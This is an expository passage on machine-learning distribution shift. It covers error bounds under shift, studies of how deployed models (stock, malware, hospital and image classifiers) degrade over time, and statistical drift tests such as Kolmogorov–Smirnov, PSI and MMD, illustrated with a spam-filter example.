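In the A/B example of the previous section, the worst critic disagrees with the filter only on B, which rises from 40% to 58% of the mail. Leaving out the sampling term, the limit is 20% plus that 18-point rise, or 38%. The filter's error stays below this limit under covariate shift (17.75%) and label shift (26%), but reaches 100% if concept shift makes the filter wrong on every email.

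Rosenfeld and Garg justify their assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the old labels implies that the classifier has low error on the new inputs, then low error is more likely than the true labels following a very complicated rule. This argument is reasonable for photographs but less so for spam, because senders choose their emails to make the filter fail.

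The paper also acknowledges that, apart from sampling terms, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to believe the bound will hold on a new shift. Like λ, the assumption can't be checked without labels from deployment. The case for the bound rests mostly on how often it has held.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with δ = 1%. The critic was a linear classifier applied to either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw output scores for each class. They reported results separately for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal whether an input is old or new. They expected the bound to be less reliable for these networks, because this training makes it harder for a critic to treat old and new inputs differently.

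| Critic's input | Bound held, ordinary training | Average gap to true error | Bound held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap to true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Logits | 98.9% | 15 points | 75% | 9 points |

Four methods that estimate the error rather than bound it gave estimates that were too low in at least 70% of the tests. The bound is much more conservative, but a limit 28 points above the true error will often be too high to act on.

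In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tighten the bound. Where old and new inputs overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier on similar cases, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore reduce the reward for disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. With logits and ordinary training, this cut the average gap from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the share of tests in which the bound held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ = 1%, it should have held in at least 99%. They also derive a version that allows the labelling rule to change, but this version includes λ again.

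A flaw in how the critic is trained can also make the limit too low. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, a critic trained with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss function can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. To disagree with a classifier, a critic only has to score one other class above the classifier's choice, but the loss pushes the average score of all the other classes above it. The problem doesn't arise with two classes, as in spam filtering.

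The corrected loss penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's choice. It gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, which makes the bounds higher and more reliable. In a repeat of the original experiments, however, the bounds from both losses failed more often than guaranteed at small values of δ.

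## How much deployed models lose over time

The guarantees for limited drift require a developer to assume how fast the data change. That speed is hard to estimate from other models' losses, because they vary widely. Among models that predict stock prices, recognise malware or warn of sepsis, researchers found that some had no detectable loss and others lost more than half of their score.

### The study behind the 91% figure

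A widely repeated claim is that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with time. The number comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which used 32 datasets: flight departure delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, patient waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers paired each dataset with four types of model (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), giving 128 combinations.

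The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each with a random start date and a random model age. For each one, they trained the model on the year of data before the start date and measured its mean squared error on test data from that time. They measured the error again on data from days, months or years later, and divided the second figure by the first. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as when it was new, and 2 means its error has doubled.

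Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, but they give no rule for deciding when a pair has degraded. The paper's only threshold is in a separate analysis, which counts a model as accurate until the ratio reaches 2. At that point the squared error has doubled, so the typical error has grown by about 41%. If they counted any upward trend in error as degradation, the 91% figure doesn't measure how large the losses were.

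The figure also doesn't describe models in general. All four types of model predicted numbers, so none of the 128 model-dataset pairs involved a classifier. Squared error changes with every small change in a prediction, whereas a classifier's error rate changes only when predictions switch between right and wrong. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model fit well at the start, and only datasets with several complete years and no abrupt changes. Airports and stocks from one country make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the pairs are far from independent. The simulated deployments also overlap, because the Basel data cover only about ten years.

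The patterns of degradation are more useful than the percentage. In some pairs, the error rose gradually, no faster than linearly. In others, the model worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Some errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the data showed no visible seasonal pattern. A model with such a cycle can seem degraded after six months and recover by the twelfth. On the weather data, the error of a neural network trained on three months had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than that of the same network trained on a full year.

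On that weather data, linear regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network with the same training and test data began to fail after about a year. Vela and colleagues are right that the amount of drift doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. But they go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift and that its true causes lie in the models. A fixed model has a fixed expected error on a fixed distribution, so if its expected error rises, the distribution must have changed, even if the change isn't visible in a plot.

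The same drift can harm one model but not another. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is on average the same as today's, and the training data contain only temperatures between 0 and 25 degrees. After a day at 35 degrees, a linear model extends its line and correctly predicts 35. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it predicts at most 25, which is at least 10 degrees too low. A neural network could do either, depending on how it extrapolates. Vela and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave the causes of the instability to later research.

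### Classifiers tested on later years

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled six classification tasks with dated examples. They trained models on the earlier years and tested them on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. To check whether the later cases were simply harder, they also trained models on all years together and tested them on the same later cases. If the cases were simply harder, training on all years should help little.

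| Task | Years of data | Test on training years | Test on later years | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a pupil from a school portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (C-statistic) | 2008–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
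| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The losses average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. As a check, Yao and colleagues also trained models on data from all years. This recovered most or all of the loss in five tasks, so the passage of time is a good explanation for those losses. It made predictions of hospital readmission worse, but the paper presents the check as a success on every task.

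The benchmark includes only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so it can't show how common such losses are. It excludes a rainfall dataset because there was no clear performance gap. A model trained on data from October to April classified rainfall from May to August with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 47.6% after training on all months.

Even in these selected tasks, a model's age does not reliably predict how much performance it loses. The portrait classifiers did better on pictures from 1991–1996 than on pictures from 1981–1986. The losses also depend on chance in training. Among models predicting deaths in hospital, runs that differed only in their random seed had almost the same C-statistic on the training years (standard deviation 0.006) but varied much more on later years (standard deviation 0.09). A developer could not have told from an ordinary test set which of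 these models would keep performing well.

Yao and colleagues tried a dozen alternatives to ordinary training, including several meant to make models more robust to drift. Some helped on individual tasks, but none was consistently better.

Language models also lose accuracy over time. Angeliki Lazaridou and co-authors, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that language models predict text from after their training period less well, and that their predictions get worse the later the text was written. This happens even when the model stays the same. Updates and bugs in hosted models, described earlier, can change the results independently.

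### Malware detectors tested in time order

Malware is a harder case than news or portraits because its authors try to evade detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It compared two ways of testing. Ten-fold cross-validation mixes apps from all three years, so a detector can train on apps newer than those it is tested on. The realistic test trains on apps from 2014 and tests on apps from 2015 and 2016. The score is F1, which falls with both false alarms and missed malware.

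| Detector | F1, years mixed | F1, trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Part of this drop comes from the detector ageing, and part comes from the earlier test being too easy. Malware comes in families of close variants, much like spam campaigns, and mixing the years puts variants of the same family in both the training and the test data. The score of 0.91 therefore did not measure DREBIN's performance on unseen families.

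The detectors' ranking also changed over time. A third detector, based on deep learning, scored about the same as DREBIN when the years were mixed. In the realistic test, DREBIN was better for the first few months, but the deep-learning detector had the higher average over two years, at 0.64.

F1 scores are hard to compare with other measures of loss because they depend on how common malware is. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data with 90% malware and tested it in time order. Its F1 score was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The detector caught the same share of malware in both tests, but the second test had far more harmless apps and therefore far more false alarms.

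The study counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. It left out the roughly 13% of apps in between, which a detector in use also has to classify. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even detectors retrained to counter ageing may not perform consistently over time.

### Hospital models that rank well but exaggerate risks

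Clinical prediction models can lose calibration without any change in the C-statistic (AUROC), a common measure that depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. If all of that model's predictions doubled, the ranking and the C-statistic would stay the same, but many more patients would exceed the threshold for an alarm.

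In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and co-authors built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but increasingly overpredicted that risk. The overprediction kept growing for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

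*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) adds figures for this study. The C-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, while the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter, so a fall in the event rate alone can spoil calibration without affecting how well the model ranks patients by risk. The differences between the models arose mainly because the links between patient characteristics and kidney injury also changed.

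The best type of model for one outcome may not be the best for another. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission and found that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, and surgery had become safer, which lowered the death rate. If the model overstated everyone's risk by the same proportion, a predicted risk of 10% at the end of the period meant a true risk of less than 4%. Its C-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a downward trend.

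### Recent hospital measurements

The newest detailed measurements come from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four prediction systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time. The slope in the table is the calibration slope, which is below 1 when a model's predictions overstate the differences between patients.

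| System | C-statistic before deployment | First 6 months | Later | Slope before deployment | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

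Calibration worsened first in systems A and B, as in the older studies, but system D's C-statistic fell seven points while its calibration slope fell comparatively little. Poor calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. For example, vital signs or laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when systems A and B made predictions. Some of the loss may therefore come from faults in the data supply, which retraining would not repair.

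The study has a single author and covers anonymised systems at one organisation, so others can't easily check it. Much of the fall in the calibration slope appeared within the first six months, and the move from stored records to live data, rather than ageing, may have caused some of that early fall. Doctors may also have prevented some of the events that systems A and B predicted, as in the earlier sepsis example.

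Performance changed much less at other hospitals. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records from 2018 or 2019 up to 2021. They found no significant difference in the C-statistic between years for any condition at either hospital. For kidney injury at one hospital, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. These shifts did not significantly change the models' net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones.

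Most of these researchers work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company. Performance may also have changed without the study detecting a significant difference, especially for sepsis and delirium, which affected only about 1% to 2% of patients. Still, the models' alerts did not surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues contrast this with a sepsis model elsewhere whose alert rate more than doubled, leading the hospital to switch it off.

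### The Epic sepsis model: place more than time

A model that does worse at a hospital than in its developer's tests may have done so from the start, rather than declined over time. The sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018 is a well-documented example. Epic reported C-statistics of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

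Part of this gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. If two tests define the true class differently, the difference between their results is not a measure of drift.

A comparison of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence of how performance varies by hospital, because it covers the same model over the same period, January 2020 to June 2022. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine C-statistics, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University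 of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The 18-point spread between hospitals is more than twice the largest loss over time in Kopanitsa's four systems.

Later results show no sign that the model kept declining. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran it in the background at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. It scored 0.65 to 0.84, higher overall than at the nine hospitals a few years earlier. This doesn't prove that it improved, because the hospitals and scoring methods differed. At Emory Healthcare, the scoring method alone changed the second version's C-statistic from 0.90, with one score per hospital stay, to 0.76, with every prediction scored separately. A hospital that changed its method between two reviews could mistake such a difference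 for decay.

That second version, which each site tuned on its own past patients before use, scored 0.82 to 0.92. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed between sites: it was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the studies in the meta-analysis had largely covered its first-generation models. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

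Some models perform well when moved to a new health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Its C-statistic there was between 0.906 and 0.960.

### Rebuilt test sets that lowered accuracy

Accuracy can also fall on a new test set, even when researchers try to reproduce the old one. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and co-authors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the photograph collections from earlier sections, drawing new images from the same sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which suggests that years of reusing the old test sets had not caused the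 losses.

Most of the ImageNet accuracy loss depended on how the researchers selected images. They had asked people whether each candidate image showed the intended object, and used the answers to build three test sets. For one, they tried to match how often people had confirmed the original images, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 points. For another, they chose the images that people confirmed most often, and accuracy rose by about 2 points. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and co-authors showed that noise in the measured confirmation rates had distorted the matching. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained.

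The same thing can happen with a spam filter. Suppose it gets 3% of clear-cut emails wrong and 30% of ambiguous ones, and a tenth of the mail is ambiguous. Last year the company tested the filter only on emails that two employees had labelled the same way, which excluded the ambiguous ones, and measured an error rate of 3%. This year it tests the filter on all emails and measures 5.7%. The measured error has nearly doubled, although neither the filter nor the mail has changed.

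### Whether a rate of decay carries over

No rate from these studies can serve as a default for another task. The studies measure different things, and a doubling of squared error, a loss of 0.3 in F1 and a calibration slope of 0.7 have no common scale. Results differ even when the task is nominally the same. Models for acute kidney injury lost calibration over nine years in US veterans' hospitals, but showed no such shift over several years in two German hospitals. On the Basel weather data, whether any failure occurred depended on the choice of model.

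A rate of decay therefore applies only to the model, place and period in which it was measured. The kinds of failure carry over better to other deployments. In the clinical studies, calibration usually worsened before ranking did, so a stable C-statistic is weak evidence that a model's alarms are still correct. Detectors with adversaries will probably face kinds of input that no earlier test contained.

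A developer with dated labels can measure past decay on her own task, much as Vela and colleagues did. With three years of labelled mail, she can train a filter on the first year and test it on each month of the next two. Comparing each month's error with that of the same month a year earlier helps to separate ageing from seasonal changes. She should keep the labelling rules constant and repeat the training with several random seeds and starting dates. The steepest rise in error gives her a first estimate of the drift speed to use in the previous section's formulas. But all the starting dates share the same two years of later mail, which will not include a spam technique that first appears in the fourth year.

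## Tests that compare new inputs with old ones

A developer who waits for labels may learn about a new spam technique weeks after it appears. A drift test can respond the same day because it needs only inputs. It compares new emails with stored ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm means that the mail has changed, but the filter may not be making more mistakes, because the same change in inputs can occur with very different error rates.

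### How a drift test works

Most drift tests follow the same steps:

1. Store reference data, such as the inputs of last year's test emails.
2. Collect a window of new inputs, such as today's mail.
3. Compute a distance, a number that is near zero when the two samples look alike and grows as they diverge.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little by chance, so the threshold has to allow for this. At the 5% level, the threshold is the distance that only 5% of windows would exceed if there were no drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find it by simulation. The method is to draw many artificial windows from the old distribution, compute each window's distance from the reference data, and take the value that 95% of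 these distances stay below. The p-value of a real window is the share of artificial windows that are at least as far from the reference data as the real one.

If the company uses only the previous month's inputs as its reference data, it can miss slow drift because each monthly change is small.

### Four common tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value z, let F_old(z) and F_new(z) be the shares of old and new cases at or below z. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

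D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 30% of old emails and 48% of new ones have at most 500 characters, and the gap is no larger at any other length. Then the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.18. For a continuous feature and n cases in each sample, the test detects a difference at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36·√(2/n). The test requires values that have an order, so it doesn't suit a feature such as the sender's mailing service. According to DataEval's software guide *Distribution Shift*, the test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution. For rare extreme values, the guide recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails.

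The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure in banking, and it works for categories too. The developer sorts the cases into groups. For a numerical feature, she often uses ten groups with equal shares of the old data. If q_j is the old share of group j and p_j the new one,

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j)·ln(p_j/q_j)

The population stability index is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where p and q are the old and new input distributions. In the earlier A/B example, the share of mail from known senders fell from 60% to 42%, and the share from unknown senders rose from 40% to 58%. The index is therefore −0.18·ln(0.7) + 0.18·ln(1.45), or 0.13. Under a widely used rule from a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, values below 0.1 count as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 are a reason to investigate, and higher values indicate a substantial change. A value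 of 0.13 is thus a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the filter got better or worse. The index is the same under the covariate shift, which lowered the error rate from 20% to 17.75%, and the label shift, which raised it to 26%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It requires a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared distance is

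MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

where each average covers all pairs of the kind shown. In the A/B example, let the kernel be 1 if two emails have the same value and 0 otherwise. Two old emails match 52.0% of the time, two new ones 51.3%, and an old and a new one 48.4%, which gives 0.520 + 0.513 − 0.968, or about 0.065. To set the threshold, the developer pools all the emails, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance. She repeats this perhaps 100 times and raises an alarm if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 emails in each sample, there are about 200 million.

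The fourth test trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in the divergence estimate of Ben-David, Blitzer and co-authors. The developer splits each sample in half, trains on the first halves, and measures accuracy on the second. If there is no drift and the halves have equal sizes, the classifier does no better than guessing, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. In the A/B example, the best such classifier is right 59% of the time. If it classifies 118 of 200 held-out emails correctly, chance alone would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time.

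The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the PSI can miss changes that leave each feature's distribution intact. Suppose half of last year's emails had a link and half had an attachment, independently, and now half have both and half have neither. The share of emails with each feature is still 50%, so the PSI of each feature is zero. MMD or an old-versus-new classifier can detect this change.

### Small windows and huge ones

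The same distance can be a clear sign of drift or mere noise, depending on the number of cases. The table gives the thresholds at the 5% level. The PSI thresholds are based on ten groups, with the old shares treated as exactly known. Without drift, n·PSI then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

| Emails per sample | Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold | PSI threshold |
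|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000017 |

With 100 emails in each sample, the gap of 0.18 in email lengths is not significant, but it would be with 200. If a feature with a bell-shaped distribution shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, the true gap is 0.08, which reaches the threshold only when each sample has nearly 600 emails.

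Large samples cause the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 50% of a bank's 100,000 customers are men when it builds a credit model, and 50.5% of 100,000 customers are men later. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability, although few bankers would care about the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues treat the original 50% as exact. Allowing for sampling error there too gives a p-value of about 2.5%, so the test still rejects stability at the 5% level.

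Lewis's fixed thresholds do not depend on sample size. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) simulated ten equally common groups and counted how often the index reached 0.25. It did so in 23.6% of simulations with 50 cases and no drift, but in only 0.03% of those with 500 cases and a moderate shift. They present both figures as failures, but the second is less clearly one, because the moderate shift has a true index of 0.1 and a larger sample correctly places it below 0.25. Anyone who considers such a shift serious needs a lower threshold.

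One proposal is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points in any group, instead of whether anything has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using an effect size, which depends on the share of cases in each group but not on the total number of cases. The effect size is 0.01 for the bank's customers, far below their suggested limit of 0.1, and 0.37 in the A/B example. One of DataEval's detectors calculates as if no window had more than 75 cases, so that it doesn't flag trivial differences in large batches.

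Limiting how much the inputs may change can also limit the change in error, but only under covariate shift. Potgieter and colleagues show this for a bank's average default rate, and the same calculation works for an email filter. The earlier filter, which blocks emails with more than five links, misclassifies 2% of emails without links, 32% of those with one to five, and 2% of those with more than five. If no group's share changes by more than 5 points and these three rates stay the same, the overall error rate can change by at most 5% × (2% + 32% + 2%), or 1.8 points.

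### False alarms from many features and many days

Suppose a filter has 20 independent features and the company tests each of them every day at the 5% level. Without any drift, the company gets one false alarm a day on average, and 64% of days have at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.25%. At most 5% of days then have a false alarm, which still allows an average of 1.5 days with false alarms a month. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a 30-day month at 5%, the company has to divide the level by 600, the number of tests in the month. With 100 emails per sample, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.19 to 0.32. Keeping the threshold at 0.19 would take about 2.7 times as many emails.

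A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. The DataEval guide recommends it for finding which features have drifted, and Bonferroni when a single drifting feature is enough to require action.

Repeatedly testing a growing sample also produces false alarms. As Ackerman and colleagues explain, an ordinary test is valid only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance and doesn't test before reaching it. If she tests an average at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Ackerman and colleagues instead use sequential change-point tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm on each new case at a fixed α, given that there has been none before. With α at 0.01%, false alarms occur about once every 10,000 cases.

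All these calculations also assume that cases are independent. If a company compares 2,000 old emails with 2,000 new ones, and each set comes from 200 spam campaigns, the threshold for independent emails is 0.043, but the right one is closer to 0.14. With the lower threshold, the company will get alarms whenever one campaign ends and another begins.

### Comparisons of detectors

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of drift tests in *Failing Loudly*, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered the test set in many ways, such as by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing part of a class, and applied each change to 10%, 50% or all of the images it targeted. Then they counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. Some methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. One used the probabilities that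 an ordinary image classifier assigned to the ten classes, and another used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on output of an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
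| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The researchers were surprised that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. Testing ten class probabilities also requires a much smaller correction than testing the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The percentages depend on the mix of simulated changes, so they don't predict how often a method would detect real drift. When the researchers removed only part of a class, the test on class probabilities detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

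Two of the changes the tests detected were harmless. The COIL-100 collection contains images of objects from all sides, and a classifier trained on images from half of the angles did just as well on the other half. The tests also found a difference between MNIST's own training and test data, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training data lean slightly further to the right. That difference has a p-value below one in a billion, but it doesn't hurt accuracy.

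Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days, using census records with 14 features. Without drift, the PSI with a threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on 1.6 days with 200. The chi-squared approximation predicts the result for 50 cases, because each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so an alarm on at least one of 14 is almost certain. The other methods rarely raised false alarms. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days and a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones on up to 46%, while MMD almost always missed it. Singh attributes this to MMD's default kernel settings. A single distance across all 14 features can also obscure a change in one of them.

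The study is less informative about corrections for multiple tests. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also raised alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30, although even a single daily test at the 5% level should raise false alarms on an average of 1.5.

A fair comparison of drift detectors needs equal false-alarm rates, because a detector that raises more alarms also catches more drift. *What Changed?* (2026) equalises the rates by adjusting each detector on data without drift before testing it on data with drift. Most of the detectors it tests monitor a classifier's errors instead of its inputs. Two of these raised false alarms at every setting tried, which a comparison at the default settings could have hidden.

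### How drift scores relate to performance

The filter that counts links shows how far a drift score can diverge from the error rate. The table gives the PSI for the five changes described earlier, each starting from an error rate of 5.0%.

| Change in the mail | PSI | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many more emails with over five links | 0.73 | 5.0% |
| Fewer borderline emails | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| More borderline emails | 0.54 | 14.0% |
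| Less spam among borderline emails | 0 | 2.8% |
| More spam among emails without links | 0 | 14.0% |

The change with the largest index did not affect the error rate, and the number of errors can nearly triple while the index is zero.

Experiments have found both kinds of mismatch. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a random forest to detect fraud and tested it on later periods. The distribution of the features shifted, but performance showed no statistically significant drop, though there may have been a drop too small for the test to detect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found the opposite. It simulated a concept shift by gradually weakening the link between whether a condition interferes with people's work and whether they seek treatment. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell substantially, but the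 Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values stayed well above 5% at all 20 steps.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm when several things change at once. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated a drop in listening and, separately, a database fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The F1 score changed by an average of 0.12 after the drop and 0.09 after the fault, but by only 0.06 when both happened together, probably because their effects partly cancelled out.

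Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between drift metrics and actual performance loss as weak, citing two studies of practitioners. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). Leest's own group held focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The claim therefore rests on engineers' experience, not on a correlation measured across many deployed models. It fits the experiments above, but it can't be used to estimate how often a drift alarm is worth acting on.

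These tests are still standard practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and lists 19 that use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to detect data drift, nine that use the stability index and one that uses MMD. It notes that the shifts such methods detect may not affect performance. A newer review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 tested theirs offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine tested theirs in live production.

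### Finding broken data feeds

The main argument for drift tests is that they require few resources and give immediate results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which compares ways of monitoring risk models while labels are missing, rates tests of the inputs as nearly real-time. Labels take longer to arrive. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions was always at least two weeks late and sometimes never came.

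Speed matters most when a data feed breaks, and such faults often cause changes large enough to detect in a small window. In an earlier example, a software update stripped the links from every email and the filter's error rate rose to 48%. Last year 45% of emails had no links, so 20 independent emails would all lack links about once in 8.6 million tries. The company could detect the fault within minutes, without waiting for labels and with almost no risk of a false alarm. The stability index is less convenient here than a simple count because it is infinite when a group is empty in one of the samples, unless the software leaves out that group or adds a small number to it.

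Less obvious faults can look like real changes in the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone for marketing purposes. Every customer gains one enquiry and some appear riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. A drift test would flag the feature but could not distinguish these marketing checks from a real rise in credit applications. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed database join and a real drop in activity can produce the same shift in the inputs.

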